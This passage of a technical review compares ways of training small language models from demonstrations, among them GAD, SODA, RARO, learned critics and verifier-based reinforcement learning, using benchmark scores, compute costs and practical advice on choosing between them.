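GPT-4o, the judge, may have favored GAD's replies partly for their length, since they ran longer than SFT's and the scoring prompt asks it to consider the level of detail. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with GAD scored 52.1, higher than the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5 Chat. The student's higher score is probably due more to presentation than to ability.

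Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, question whether this kind of copying needs a critic at all. Their method has three stages:

1. The untouched student writes one reply to each training prompt.
2. SFT trains the student briefly on the teacher's replies.
3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the teacher's reply to its own earlier one.

DPO is a way of learning from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. If y⁺ is the teacher's reply, y⁻ the student's old reply, q the student in training and q_w the student after stage 2, the loss for a pair is

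−log σ( β log[q(y⁺)/q_w(y⁺)] − β log[q(y⁻)/q_w(y⁻)] ).

At the start of stage 3, q equals q_w, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the teacher's reply and cuts that of the old reply to a quarter. The difference between the log ratios is then log 8, σ(log 8) is 8/9, and the loss falls to 0.12. Each log ratio has the form of a likelihood-ratio reward, so the student is in effect its own critic.

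The table gives GPT-4o's scores on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data. A score of 50 means the judge rated the student's replies as highly as GPT-4o's own.

| Student | Untrained | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

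Over four student models and four sets of prompts, SODA beat GAD in 14 of 16 cases, tied in one and lost one, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues copied the scores for the other three columns from Ye and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences between the two sets of judging runs could account for some of the lead. But even matching GAD would be a good result for SODA, because it needs far less compute.

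The method works better when the rejected replies come from the student itself, because a student gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it wouldn't make. When Chen and colleagues replaced the student's old replies with those of a different small model, the scores of the two three-billion-parameter students fell by about one point. Deliberately bad replies from GPT-4o mini lowered the scores by 1.5 and 2.2 points, which left the Llama student below plain SFT.

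Replacing the rejected replies with newer ones from the student also gave worse results than keeping the old ones. Updating them at step 100 lowered the score by about a point, and updating them at step 200 lowered it by 1.4 and 1.7 points. As the student improves, it is no longer right to label its newer replies as worse than the teacher's. A frozen discriminator has to score any new text the student writes, while DPO only compares two fixed replies, which may explain why Ye and colleagues' experience with a frozen discriminator appears to be the opposite.

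That explanation also suggests why SODA may not carry over to reasoning. Like the naive split, SODA labels every teacher reply good and every student reply bad. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that a small student's replies are almost always inferior, and they expect the assumption to weaken for students of 72 billion parameters or more. In mathematics it fails for much smaller students. The untrained seven-billion-parameter policy in Cai and colleagues' experiments already solves 44.2% of DeepMath's test problems, so SODA would train such a policy to avoid many correct solutions.

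Chen and colleagues write that their method, SODA, reasons better than SFT, but they tested it only on chat prompts. The nearest test on mathematics is a baseline from Cai and colleagues, who ran three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer preferred to the policy's. The best round scored 2.7 to 5.4 points below SFT on DeepMath, depending on size. However, the baseline started from the SFT policy that had learned to answer without reasoning, so it is not a fair test of SODA either.

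### How close a learned reward comes to a verifier

In Fanconi and colleagues' nine settings, training with a verifier that rewards correct answers beat both SFT on demonstrations alone and every version of R-AIRL. On GSM8K, R-AIRL closed 83% to 92% of the gap between SFT and the verifier. This is a good result for a learned critic, but GSM8K's expert answers are also its answer key, so anyone who had them could have used the verifier from the start.

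The gap is wider for RARO, whose critic has to work out which answer is right. On DeepMath, training with a verifier raised the three policies by 16 to 22 points over their untrained scores, and RARO achieved 55% to 60% of that improvement. On Countdown, where a critic can check an answer with a little arithmetic, RARO achieved 94%.

The pattern is consistent with the critic's reward being only as good as its ability to judge answers. It also suggests caution about fields with no verifier. Learned rewards are meant for those fields, but answers there are often harder to judge than a Countdown expression, and no one can measure how much accuracy is lost by using the critic.

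### What the extra training costs

Each RARO training step takes 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needs more steps. Cai and colleagues don't give a single figure for the extra steps. If RARO needed twice as many, a full run would take 2.3 times as long on Countdown and 2.6 times as long on DeepMath.

SFT takes much less compute than RARO or reinforcement learning with a verifier. Cai and colleagues ran SFT on eight H100 GPUs for every policy size. Their reinforcement learning runs, with or without a verifier, used 16 for the two smaller policies and 32 for the largest. The RARO policy also takes more compute to run, because it writes a long trace while the SFT policy writes only an answer.

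The other methods have similar overheads:

- **rePIRL** took 13.3 hours to train the three-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, compared with 9 hours for training on the verifier alone. Wu and colleagues call this about 1.4 times as long, though it is nearer 1.5. PRIME took 14.6 hours.
- **R-AIRL** updates its critic more often than its policy. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that this is heavier than SFT but give no timings.
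- **GAD** took about 40 hours for a seven-billion-parameter student on eight H100s by Chen and colleagues' measurements, and SODA took about four. SODA also used 36.6 gigabytes of memory per processor where GAD used 50.4, since it has no discriminator to store.

Demonstrations also have a cost, but it is the same for SFT as for a critic. Wu and colleagues found that, in mathematics, traces from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 gave results comparable to those from Claude's traces.

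A critic can also help after training by choosing among sampled answers, which partly makes up for the resources it uses, but majority voting needs no critic and often does better when there are many samples.

### The baseline that is missing

None of these comparisons includes a strong version of SFT for reasoning. Ye and colleagues mention several 2025 projects, including s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts, that fine-tune a student on long reasoning traces from a much stronger model. Those traces contain the false starts and corrections that a policy needs to learn to recover from mistakes. But the human solutions in GSM8K are short and almost always right the first time, and RARO's baseline had no traces.

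The policies in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved between 56% and 61% of AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. Fanconi and colleagues' fine-tuned policy solved about 3%. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the fine-tuning traces, but the gap is far larger than any gain from a critic in either experiment. A critic may therefore be more useful as a second stage after SFT on long traces than as a replacement for it.

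Fine-tuning first can lower accuracy, as it did in Wu and colleagues' runs, but Ye and colleagues found that a warm-up epoch of SFT helped adversarial training. Ye and colleagues trained their student models to imitate chat replies, with a judge scoring the output, so the benefit may not extend to long solutions. Comparing the fine-tuned policy with the original before further training would show which case applies.

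The policies are also small, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. On DeepMath, RARO's lead over SFT grew with model size, from 5.6 points to 10.1 and then 15.2, partly because SFT improved so little on the untrained models. On Countdown, the three-billion-parameter policy did worse than the 1.5-billion one, whether trained with RARO (49.7% against 54.4%) or with a verifier (53.5% against 57.7%). Cai and colleagues suspect a fault in how reinforcement learning handles larger models' probabilities. Any prediction from these experiments about a model a hundred times larger would be a guess.

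### Which method to choose

If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning on that check is the better starting point. It beat every method based only on demonstrations in these experiments and needs no critic. Adding a critic brought gains of about four points in coding and smaller ones in mathematics, so it makes sense mainly when the program's reward is too sparse, for example because the policy fails most of the problems.

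If nobody can write a checker but the demonstrations include full reasoning, supervised fine-tuning is the natural method to try first. It takes little compute and provides a baseline that any critic has to beat. Traces that show the expert correcting mistakes are probably more useful than polished solutions. A critic is worth trying if the fine-tuned policy still fails in ways that practice could fix, such as abandoning a promising approach after one slip.

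The case for a learned reward over SFT is strongest when the demonstrations contain only answers. SFT on bare answers discarded the policy's reasoning and barely improved accuracy on DeepMath, while RARO improved every policy that Cai and colleagues tried. However, the critic must be able to judge the answers. Researchers can check this before the full run, using a small set of questions that experts have already graded.

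It makes sense to try SODA before GAD when training a student model to imitate a chat model's style, because SODA scored at least as well in nearly every case and took a tenth of the training time. SODA is a poor choice when the student's own replies are often right.
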